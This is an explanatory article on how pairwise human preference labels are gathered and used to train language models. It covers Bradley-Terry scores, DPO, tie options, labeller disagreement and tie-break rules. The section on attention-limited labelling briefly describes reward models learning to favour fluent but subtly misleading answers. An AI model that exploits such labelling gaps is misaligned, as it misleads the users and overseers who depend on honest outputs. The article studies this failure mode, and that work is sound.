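# Ties and cycles in pairwise human preference labels for training AI

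## How pairwise choices are used to train AI systems

A pairwise preference label records which of two outputs a person judged to be better. Developers collect many such labels to train AI systems, mainly language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request (the prompt). The labels cover qualities that no program can check, such as the clarity of an explanation. Their best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use the labels to train a scoring program and then use its scores to train the language model.

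The method came to language models from robotics and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons of short video clips, which the researchers made in less than an hour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to OpenAI's GPT-3. Labellers, the people who compare outputs and record which is better, preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

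The usual training methods assume that each comparison has a winner and that the winners reflect one order from worst to best. But people sometimes see no difference between two outputs, and sometimes they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### From the labeller's screen to a stored label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person who compared them preferred the Ramaphosa answer (A) to the Zuma answer (B).

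Some labeling interfaces let people pick only a winner, while others let them rate how strongly they prefer one answer. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Most developers then reduce the response to "chosen" and "rejected", so the training record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the strength of the preference.

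Labellers can also rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 comparisons. Pairs taken from one ranking can't form a cycle because they all follow the same order, but comparisons made separately can.

A stored label records one person's judgement, and another person may judge the same pair differently. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

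### From labels to scores

Most training on these labels rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item one score, r, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 0.405 more than the Zuma answer. Then exp(−0.405) is about 0.667, and 1/(1 + 0.667) is 0.60, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the Ramaphosa answer 60% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

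Adding ten points to both scores does not change the comparison between them, so a score has no meaning by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises developers to test a scoring program on comparisons held back from training and not to treat its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

That scoring program is the reward model. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. For each stored label, the training procedure computes a score for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer, and from them a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

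loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

When A's score is 0.405 higher than B's, the loss is 0.51 if the labeller chose A and 0.92 if the labeller chose B. Each training step changes the network to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a larger change when the prediction was further off. If many labellers compare the same pair and 60% choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 0.405, so the gap encodes the share of votes.

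Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, observe that usually at most one labeller judges each pair, so a reward model has to estimate vote shares from similar pairs. Its predictions can match labellers' choices about as often as labellers agree with each other. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

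The formula also implies that people almost never choose the worse answer when the other is far better, but in practice they still make such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person chooses at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%.

After the reward model is trained, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers penalize the language model for drifting far from its starting version, because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

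### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train on the same labels without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known mathematical result: in the language model that maximizes a score subject to the drift penalty, each answer's probability is its probability in the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

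Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this relation to solve for the score. An answer's score equals a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The result is the loss given above, with the scaled log ratios in place of the reward model's scores, so training can adjust the language model directly.

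If β is 0.1, then for DPO to express the 60% preference for the Ramaphosa answer, the ratio of that answer's probability to the Zuma answer's must be about 57 times as high in the trained model as in the starting model. DPO removes a training stage but still assumes that a single score underlies every choice.

### Why comparisons and not ratings

Labellers who rate answers from one to five need a stable standard, so that a "four" means the same thing on Monday as on Friday, and the same thing from one labeller to another. To compare two answers, they need only the answers themselves. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes expressing a preference as "often far easier" for people than assigning calibrated scores. Lambert says people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better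 one.

Christiano and colleagues gave the same reason for choosing comparisons, having found that people were much more consistent in comparing clips than in scoring them. They reported this from experience, not as a measured result. They also trained reward models on either comparisons or total scores, but a simulator supplied both, so the experiment tested what a network learns from easily rather than how consistent people are. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the scores varied so much there. In the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

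### Where human comparisons are still used

Human comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code. For more open-ended tasks, some developers write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and have another language model apply them one by one, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Developers still use comparisons mainly where they have neither a reference answer nor an automatic check.

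The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows this division of labour. Its general reinforcement-learning stage uses fixed rules, a language model that grades against a reference answer, and, for requests without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preference data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on web text and other data. Google's later summary of Gemini's training data (2026) also lists it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names "preference selection" as one way paid crowd workers help improve the company's models.

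Newer methods also use pairwise comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that general rubrics written by people predicted human choices between research reports at close to chance. The researchers then trained models to write a separate rubric for each request. The smaller model's rubrics matched 61.0% of human choices when it was trained on a language model's verdicts and 64.6% when it was trained on human preferences. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model that reasons in text, partly on data from HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons with written reasons.

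Other developers reuse old judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model for open-ended requests, with no new human labels. The way earlier labellers and dataset builders handled ties and disagreements can therefore affect later models trained without new labels.

### Transitivity and cycles

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A cycle is a set of preferences that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking agrees with all three of these preferences. A labeller who must pick a winner from each pair of three outputs can answer in eight ways. Six match the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

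Choices vary between people and from one occasion to the next, so there are also versions of transitivity for probabilities:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if labellers choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two shares.

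Throughout the table, labellers choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Only their choices between A and C change.

| A over C | Weak version | Strong version | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | holds | holds | fits exactly |
| 72% | holds | holds | does not fit |
| 55% | holds | fails | does not fit |
| 40% | fails (a cycle) | fails | does not fit |

The Bradley-Terry model is the strictest of the three conditions because its score gaps add up, so the odds multiply. If people choose A over B 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and B over C 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2), the model requires them to choose A over C exactly 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1). Xiao and colleagues note that preferences can therefore be transitive and still not fit the model.

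Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. A developer can arrange this by taking all winners from a good generator and all losers from a bad one. Having people judge pairs of answers does not guarantee this independence.

### What a single score cannot represent

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, A wins or B wins, and their probabilities add up to one, so it has no outcome for "no difference". Equal scores mean only that labellers will choose each answer half the time. Suppose a hundred labellers see no difference between two answers and click at random, while for another pair fifty strongly prefer A and fifty strongly prefer B. The labels for both pairs split about evenly, so both pairs end up with a score gap near zero.

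Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good. They counted this as half a win for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and discarded pairs that people could not compare. Xiao and colleagues leave ties out of their analysis, saying they "can be resolved arbitrarily". Some extended models include a tie as a separate outcome.

If each answer gets a single score, the scores cannot represent a cycle. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox. A third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C; a third rank them B, C, A; and a third rank them C, A, B. Each labeller's preferences are transitive, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's than C's, and C's than A's, which is impossible.

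Training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores give the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, by a standard statistical measure of distance, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, A, B and C receive the same score. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, as it would for three answers that nobody could tell apart.

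If the developer shows labellers the pair A and B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. The labellers' opinions have not changed, but the model now ranks the answers A, C, B, an order that none of the three groups holds.

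## What answers a labeller may give, and what a tie means

The buttons on a labeller's screen limit what a preference label can record. If the only buttons are "A is better" and "B is better", a labeller who sees no difference must still press one, and the stored label looks the same as one from a labeller who was certain. Other interfaces let the labeller choose a tie, meaning that neither output is better, or ask how strongly the labeller prefers one output.

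### Answer formats

In a forced choice, the labeller must name a winner. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses this format for long research reports. The buttons read "Prefer Report 1" and "Prefer Report 2", and the labeller must also write the main reason for the choice. Because people tend to pick a favourite after skimming the opening paragraphs, the guidelines set a reading order. The labeller lists the request's requirements, reads each report in full without comparing them, and rereads them side by side before choosing.

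Christiano and colleagues let labellers press "tie" instead of picking a winner if two video clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they did not understand what was happening. For a task in which a simulated pendulum had to be kept upright, the instructions told labellers to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tells" in which it had moved off the side of the screen. The researchers trained on the ties, counting each as half a win for each clip, but not on the "can't tells".

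The instructions also discouraged both answers. For the Atari games, they asked labellers to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. For a hopping robot, they told labellers to prefer the robot whose centre was higher if both had moved about equally far to the right. Such a rule turns ties into preferences, but these preferences reflect the developer's criterion rather than the labeller's own view.

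Some interfaces separate good ties from bad ones. In *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on an open multilingual language model, labellers can choose "Both good" when the answers follow the guidelines about equally well and "Both bad" when neither fulfils the task. Another option is for prompts the labeller can't understand. Under the instructions, labellers should use ties "sparingly". The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this distinction between ties because it depends only on the difference between two scores, but a developer can use the distinction to decide whether either answer is worth imitating.

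*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) collected "both good" and "both bad" votes and counted both as ties. It also counted splits, in which two models received equal numbers of votes, as ties. Two labellers who firmly choose opposite answers therefore produce the same result as two who see no difference.

Other formats also ask how strongly the labeller prefers an answer. *Command A* (2025) describes how the company Cohere compared finished models, a separate task from collecting training labels. Labellers first scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could mark common faults. They then chose among five options: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better. Cohere counted "much better" and "slightly better" equally as wins and each tie as half a win, so a model with 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 55%. Scoring all five options separately did not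 change the ranking of models, though the scale helped labellers feel confident in their answers. The eight-point scale from early work on Claude has no middle step, so labellers must choose one answer over the other as well as rate how strongly they prefer it.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, describe three possible votes: left is better, right is better, or a draw. BigCodeArena, which extends the idea to programs that visitors can run, has both a "Tie" and a "Both Bad" option, according to Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*

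The share of ties varies widely between studies. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, labellers could declare a tie when two answers were "indistinguishable in quality". They spent about three minutes on each comparison and chose a tie in 4.9% of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), labellers compared conversations in which two versions of an assistant handled the same question, and marked 39 of 96 pairs (41%) as equally good. The outputs, labellers and instructions all differed between the two studies, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording of the tie option.

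### What a 50–50 vote can hide

When labellers are forced to choose between A and B, an even split may mean that they all guessed, that half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or that each labeller's preference shifts from one occasion to another.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which answer formats allow a developer to tell these situations apart. They describe the labellers' views of a pair with three numbers:

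- The average lean, μ, is the chance that a labeller favours A minus the chance that the labeller favours B, averaged over all labellers.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of that lean from one labeller to another.
- The no-preference share, α, is the chance that a labeller would give some answer other than A or B, such as a tie or a refusal.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that, under forced choice, a labeller without a preference flips a fair coin, so the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. This share determines μ but not α or τ. They prove that a given μ is compatible with every α up to 1 − |μ| and, for each such α, with every τ up to 1 − α − μ².

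The same ambiguity affects votes with a clear majority. If A wins by 70 votes to 30, μ is 0.4. The voters may be 70 people who firmly prefer A and 30 who firmly prefer B, in which case α is 0 and τ is 0.84. Or they may be 40 people who firmly prefer A and 60 who see no difference and split their guesses evenly, in which case α is 0.6 and τ is 0.24. If the developer trains the model to give answers like A, 30 people are worse off in the first case and nobody is in the second.

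Collecting more forced choices from anonymous labellers does not help distinguish two situations with the same μ, because any test that uses only those votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A developer needs to collect something else, for example by showing the same labeller the same pair again or by letting labellers abstain. The table shows what each method would reveal about a 50–50 vote.

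| Situation | Forced-choice vote | Labellers who give the same answer twice | Labellers who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone wavers | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50–50 | 100% | 0% |

Either question is enough to distinguish people who are guessing from two firm camps, but a developer needs both to distinguish all three situations. Repeats measure τ, which is twice the difference between how often two different labellers disagree and how often one labeller contradicts their own earlier answer. For two equal camps, these rates are 50% and 0%, so τ is 1. An option to abstain measures α directly.

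Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated labels for groups of pairs that called for different responses from the developer: averaging out noise, serving different users differently, or asking for more information. The forced-choice votes were the same in each group, and a rule that used only those votes did little better than chance at telling the groups apart. Adding only repeats or only abstentions left some groups confused with each other, while adding both made it possible to identify every group. The simulation used the proof's assumptions, so it tests the mathematics and not how people behave.

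Real labellers may break these assumptions. Someone who guessed A the first time may remember the answer and repeat it, and so appear to have a firm preference. People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts compared Chinese paintings with a tie option, and individual experts declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of their comparisons. A measured α will therefore depend partly on who is answering. It also combines people who think two outputs are equal with people who refuse to compare them, unless the interface has a separate button for each, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

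Repeating every question would double the labelling cost. Saravanan and colleagues have in mind a design in which most labels are ordinary forced choices and a smaller subset of pairs is repeated. Many preference datasets have at most one judgement per pair, so repeating even a small subset would add information they now lack.

A listening test shows the value of letting people abstain. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, asked 92 volunteers to compare recordings cleaned by four noise-removal programs. Listeners could choose either recording or "No preference". When they compared two of the programs, MeanFlowSE and StoRM, they chose a favourite about 51% of the time, and neither program had a clear lead. A forced choice would have produced a roughly even vote and hidden that about half of the answers expressed no preference. The test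 didn't repeat the preference question, so it can't show whether the listeners who chose a favourite had stable, opposite tastes or would have answered differently the next day.

### Hard because close, hard because hidden

A labeller who does not know who the South African president is may see no difference in quality between "Jacob Zuma" and "Cyril Ramaphosa", even though the two answers differ greatly in value. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are "hard because close", where the two outputs are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where one is clearly better but finding this out takes knowledge the labeller lacks or effort the labeller does not make.

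Xing expresses the distinction in a formula for the log-odds of a choice, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

log-odds = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in value the labeller would find after weighing all relevant evidence. Attention measures how much of that difference affects the choice. The default covers influences unrelated to the gap, such as the order of the answers or a liking for a familiar format.

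Suppose the default is zero. If the true gap is 0.2 and attention is 1, the log-odds are 0.2 and labellers choose A 55% of the time. If the true gap is 2 and attention is 0.1, the log-odds and the vote are the same. A reward model trained on these labels learns the same small score difference in both cases. Xing considers this dangerous because the second case includes answers that are fluent but subtly misleading, and plans that look helpful but create risks later.

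A tie option does not solve this problem, because a labeller who overlooks an error will declare a tie in good faith. A "can't tell" button helps only when labellers know that they can't judge. More votes do not solve it either. Xing proves that for any set of true scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed vote shares exactly. A developer therefore can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right, whatever model they fit.

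Low attention also makes each label less informative. The number of labels needed to tell which of two outputs is better is proportional to 1/(attention² × gap²), so if attention falls to a tenth, a developer needs about a hundred times as many labels. It may be cheaper to make each judgement more careful than to collect more labels, for example by giving labellers more time or the means to check facts. The fixed reading order for research reports is also meant to make judgements more careful. Xing also uses data from a perceptual task to show that response times and eye movements can provide information that the choices don't.

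Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers and C the worst, and labellers easily notice C's faults when comparing it with B but not with A. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair receives equally many votes, the Bradley-Terry model orders answers by their average share of wins, so it ranks B first, with 64% to A's 60%.

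### Do ties mean that two models are equally good?

Public rankings of language models score votes with the Elo system, which comes from chess. A win moves points from the loser to the winner, and a tie moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. Suppose two models have ratings of 1,200 and 1,000. The higher-rated model's expected score is 0.76, counting a win as 1 and a tie as one half. With a step size of 32, a tie moves about 8 points from the higher-rated model to the other.

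Tang and colleagues questioned whether a tie justifies this change. They studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and related sites: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. They tested four rating systems by going through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They compared the usual updates with a version that left the ratings unchanged after a tie, and both versions were used to predict every vote, including ties.

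Ignoring ties improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. These are relative gains, so the absolute gains were small. For example, the Bradley-Terry system's accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random produced no gain, so the improvement did not come merely from having fewer updates.

To see what made ties more likely, Tang and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely for requests with the lowest difficulty rating and 1.35 times as likely for those with the lowest subjectivity rating. The difference between the ratings of the two models being compared hardly mattered. Ties were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only among the tenth of votes with the largest differences.

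Lee found a much stronger link between ties and closeness. He studied pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 votes with a winner. For each pair he computed the margin, which is how far a model's share of those votes was from one half. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs with a margin of at most 0.1 (a 60–40 split or closer). The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. The number of close pairs may have been small, since only six of the 34 pairs with enough votes in the paper's main analysis were close.

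Lee averaged hundreds of votes for each pair of models, which removes most of the variation between requests, while Tang and colleagues examined single votes. Averaging can make a correlation look stronger, but it does not explain why the tie rate nearly doubled among close pairs in one study and barely changed in the other.

The range of models probably explains more. In the text votes that Tang and colleagues used, most of the rating systems predicted the winner of decided votes only about 61% of the time, which suggests that most contests were fairly even. In Lee's main analysis, the median margin was 0.321, so in a typical pair the better model won 82% of decided votes. His contests therefore ranged from close to lopsided, while those of Tang and colleagues were mostly close. Both findings can hold if ties become rare only when one model is far better, and otherwise depend mainly on the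 request. Neither Lee nor Tang and colleagues tested this on the other's data.

The studies may also have counted ties differently. Their overall tie rates are far apart, and neither paper says whether a "both bad" vote on a chat answer counts as a tie. If only one study counted such votes as ties, the two rates would measure different things.

How ties are counted also changes the margin. Lee left ties out of his main analysis. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side multiplies the margin by the share of votes that had a winner. If A wins 60% of the decided votes and 20% of all votes are ties, A's margin falls from 0.10 to 0.08. In Lee's data, counting ties this way lowered the 10th-percentile margin from 0.133 to 0.105.

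Tang and colleagues' result concerns rankings of whole models and does not directly apply to training labels. On an easy factual question, a strong model and a weak one may both give the right answer. A tie is then a correct judgement of the two answers, but a poor reason to move the models' ratings closer together. Because a reward model scores answers rather than models, such a tie is relevant evidence for training it.

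### Whether to offer a tie option

The main argument for forced choice is that people who feel unsure may still pick the better response more often than not. Suppose 20 of 100 labellers are sure and favour A by 12 to 8, while the other 80 are unsure but would choose A 60% of the time if they had to. Forced choice gives about 60 votes to 40. With a tie option, if all 80 press "tie", the developer sees only 12 votes to 8, and 20 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

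In other cases, a tie option can give stronger evidence than a forced choice. Suppose 20 labellers see that A is better and the other 80 see no difference. Forced choice again gives about 60 to 40, because the 80 guess. With a tie option the result is 20 to 0, and a fair coin would give a result this lopsided in 20 tosses less than once in 500,000 attempts. The better format therefore depends on whether unsure labellers have a slight preference or are guessing. A developer could find out by asking labellers who declare a tie to choose anyway, then checking whether they agree with one another more often than chance would predict.

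Some evidence from an AI judge suggests that apparent ties can conceal real differences. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers separately on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it saw both answers together and could choose A, B or a tie, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although the reference scores favoured one answer. Direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these, with an accuracy of 78.5%. The experiment shows that coarse scores can miss differences between answers, but it only suggests what people might reveal under forced choice, because the judge was an AI and still had a tie option.

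Forced choice also prevents labellers from using ties to avoid effort. Zhao and colleagues found that experts who declared more ties agreed less with their group's consensus, and suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. Honest ties could also lower agreement, because they leave fewer decided comparisons from which to work out an expert's ranking, which makes the ranking less precise.

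The case against forced choice is that guesses may not be random. An unsure labeller may pick the longer answer, or the one on the left. Cohere and *HREF* showed the answers in random order, which cancels a preference for one side but not a preference for length. Xing points out that a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A reward model would then learn that preference as if it were quality.

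Researchers in other fields also disagree about whether to allow a "no preference" answer. Jepsen and Jensen note that ISO 5495, an international standard for paired comparisons, does not allow one. They included it anyway, citing earlier listening studies in which a tie option tended to give more precise results.

Their own data suggest that a tie option does not stop people from guessing. In a separate task, the volunteers heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time, and guessing alone would be right a third of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about 55% of trials. In the preference task, which used the same set of pairs, they named a favourite 68% of the time. Some probably named a favourite between recordings they could not tell apart, although the odd-one-out task may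 understate what they could hear, because comparing three clips takes more memory than comparing two.

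## Tie-break rounds and fallback rules

A developer who collects several votes on the same pair has to reduce them to one preference label. The method matters because labellers often disagree. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems redraw scientific figures, independent labellers agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost the same figure, 59%, for students who compared chatbot answers in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). Both studies allowed ties, so in some of these disagreements one labeller had a preference and the other chose a tie.

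### The steps from votes to a label

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Two or more labellers judge the pair separately.
2. The developer tests whether their votes name a winner.
3. If they do not, the same or another labeller votes in a tie-break round.
4. If there is still no winner, a fallback rule fixes the label.

The test for a winner can be lenient or strict. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), three labellers chose the better of two foreign-language versions of an English recording, with no tie option, and any majority was enough. Of the 1,162 comparisons in its benchmark that had the standard three votes, 547 (47%) were decided 2–1. *HPSv3* (2025), which concerns generated images, was much stricter. It had between 9 and 19 people judge each pair and trained only on pairs for which confidence in the winner exceeded 95%.

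*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* averaged the votes of up to ten labellers and counted near-even averages as ties. The threshold was 0.2 for two models from the same family and 0.1 for models from different families. The paper chose these thresholds after examining how much the labellers disagreed, so its tie rates partly reflect that choice.

An odd number of labellers guarantees a winner only if each must pick one of the two responses. If they can also answer "tie", five labellers can split 2–2–1 and seven can split 3–3–1, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. More votes make an even split rarer but do not rule it out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses 3,000 language-reasoning questions, each answered by 100 people. On 28 of them, the two most popular answers received the same number of votes.

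In a tie-break round, the developer can ask one of the first labellers again, bring in another labeller or consult an expert. *MSAVBench* (2026), a test of video generators, had at least two experts review each test prompt. If they disagreed, a third, senior expert joined them and the majority decided. It used this procedure only for the prompts, not for the comparisons of videos.

If the tie-break round also fails, or the developer skips it, the fallback rule takes over. The common rules are:

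- Coin flip: the developer picks the winner at random. Drawing one labeller's vote at random has the same effect on a split. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with MultiPref, a dataset with four votes per pair, to imitate ordinary training data.
- Fixed order: the winner is whichever answer comes first in an order set beforehand, such as the answer on the left.
- Tie label: the dataset records that neither answer won.
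- Half a vote each: both answers receive half a win, which matters when the developer adds up wins.
- Dropping the pair: the developer leaves it out. *ResponseRank* ignores ties in both training and testing, although 26.3% of the individual votes in its version of MultiPref are ties.

Breaking ties by a fixed order always favours some answers, even though it involves no judgement. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which studies votes among AI forecasters, compares such rules with the average result over all the tied answers. Any fixed rule comes out above or below that average, depending on which answers it favours. A coin flip favours no answer, but a second run can produce different labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoids both problems by using a scrambled number (a hash) computed from the question's index and its votes, which is the same every time but follows no meaningful order.

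### A worked example

Suppose two labellers judge a pair under forced choice, and each independently chooses A with probability 0.55. Both choose A with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and both choose B with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. They disagree with probability 0.495.

| What happens after a split | A's share of the labels that name a winner | Pairs without a winner | Average votes per pair |
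|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 55.0% | 0% | 2 |
| Third labeller | 57.5% | 0% | 2.495 |
| A wins splits | 79.8% | 0% | 2 |
| B wins splits | 30.3% | 0% | 2 |
| Tie label, or dropping the pair | 59.9% | 49.5% | 2 |

If a coin flip breaks ties between two labellers, A wins as often as it would with only one labeller. When each labeller independently picks A with probability p, A wins with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. The second vote shows the developer which pairs are contested but does not make the labels more accurate.

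A third labeller raises A's share to 57.5%. Three votes on every pair would give the same result, since a third vote can't overturn a 2–0 lead. The developer saves about half a vote per pair by calling the third labeller only after a split.

Under the rule "B wins splits", B wins about 70% of the labels even though most people prefer A. The damage depends on what "B" stands for. If B is always the newer model's answer, the newer model gains an undeserved lead. If B is the answer on the right and the interface places answers at random, the rule favors each answer half the time. The answer most people prefer then has a 79.8% chance of winning when it is on the right and a 30.3% chance when it is on the left, which averages to 55%, the same as with a coin flip.

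Dropping splits exaggerates the preference for A. Among the remaining labels, the odds in favour of A are 0.3025 to 0.2025, or 1.49, compared with 1.22 for a single vote. Squaring the odds in this way doubles the Bradley-Terry score gap, from 0.20 to 0.40. Counting each split as half a vote for each answer avoids this distortion and leaves A with 55% of the votes.

### When the third vote is not independent

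The gain from 55% to 57.5% requires a third vote that does not depend on the first two. Suppose the developer asks one of the original labellers again, and they always repeat their earlier answer. After a split, that answer is as likely to be B as A, so the developer pays for a vote that works no better than a coin flip, and A still wins 55% of the time. If the labeller repeats the answer 60% of the time and otherwise judges afresh, A wins 56.0% of the time. A new labeller who sees the earlier votes and copies one at random also leaves A at 55%.

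Labellers can also make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that the errors of nine language models used as judges overlap so much that their votes are worth about two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges who each erred 30% of the time would all be wrong on only about one question in 50,000. People who all prefer long answers would also err together, and a third vote from the same group would then confirm the error.

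Even fully independent votes are less useful in a tie-break round, because the pairs that reach it are harder than average. Suppose labellers pick the better answer 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half, which makes them right 70% of the time overall. Two labellers split on 18% of the easy pairs but on 50% of the hard ones. The third vote therefore goes mostly to hard pairs and is right only 61% of the time.

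Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to settle disagreements with more votes from the same people. Their labellers compared 720 pairs of answers and, at another time, rated each answer separately. The researchers turned the ratings into extra votes, which gave four votes per pair. On the 13% of pairs with the strongest disagreement, agreement rose from −0.69 to −0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of this rise was inevitable because these pairs were picked for their disagreement. The pairs still had no clear label, and the researchers concluded that adding votes would have much the same effect as dropping the pairs.

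A split may also accurately record two opposed views. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five labellers per pair. On 24% of pairs, the labellers disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. A third vote on such a pair can help show which view is more common, but it does not correct a mistake.

### Published protocols

Few published preference datasets describe a tie-break round, but *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one clearly. It collected judgements on 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips. Two labellers judged which clip sounded more natural, and a third voted if they disagreed. The pairs received 2.49 votes on average, so about 49% of them went to a third labeller, nearly the same share as in the worked example. Collecting three votes on every pair would have taken about 50,000 more votes.

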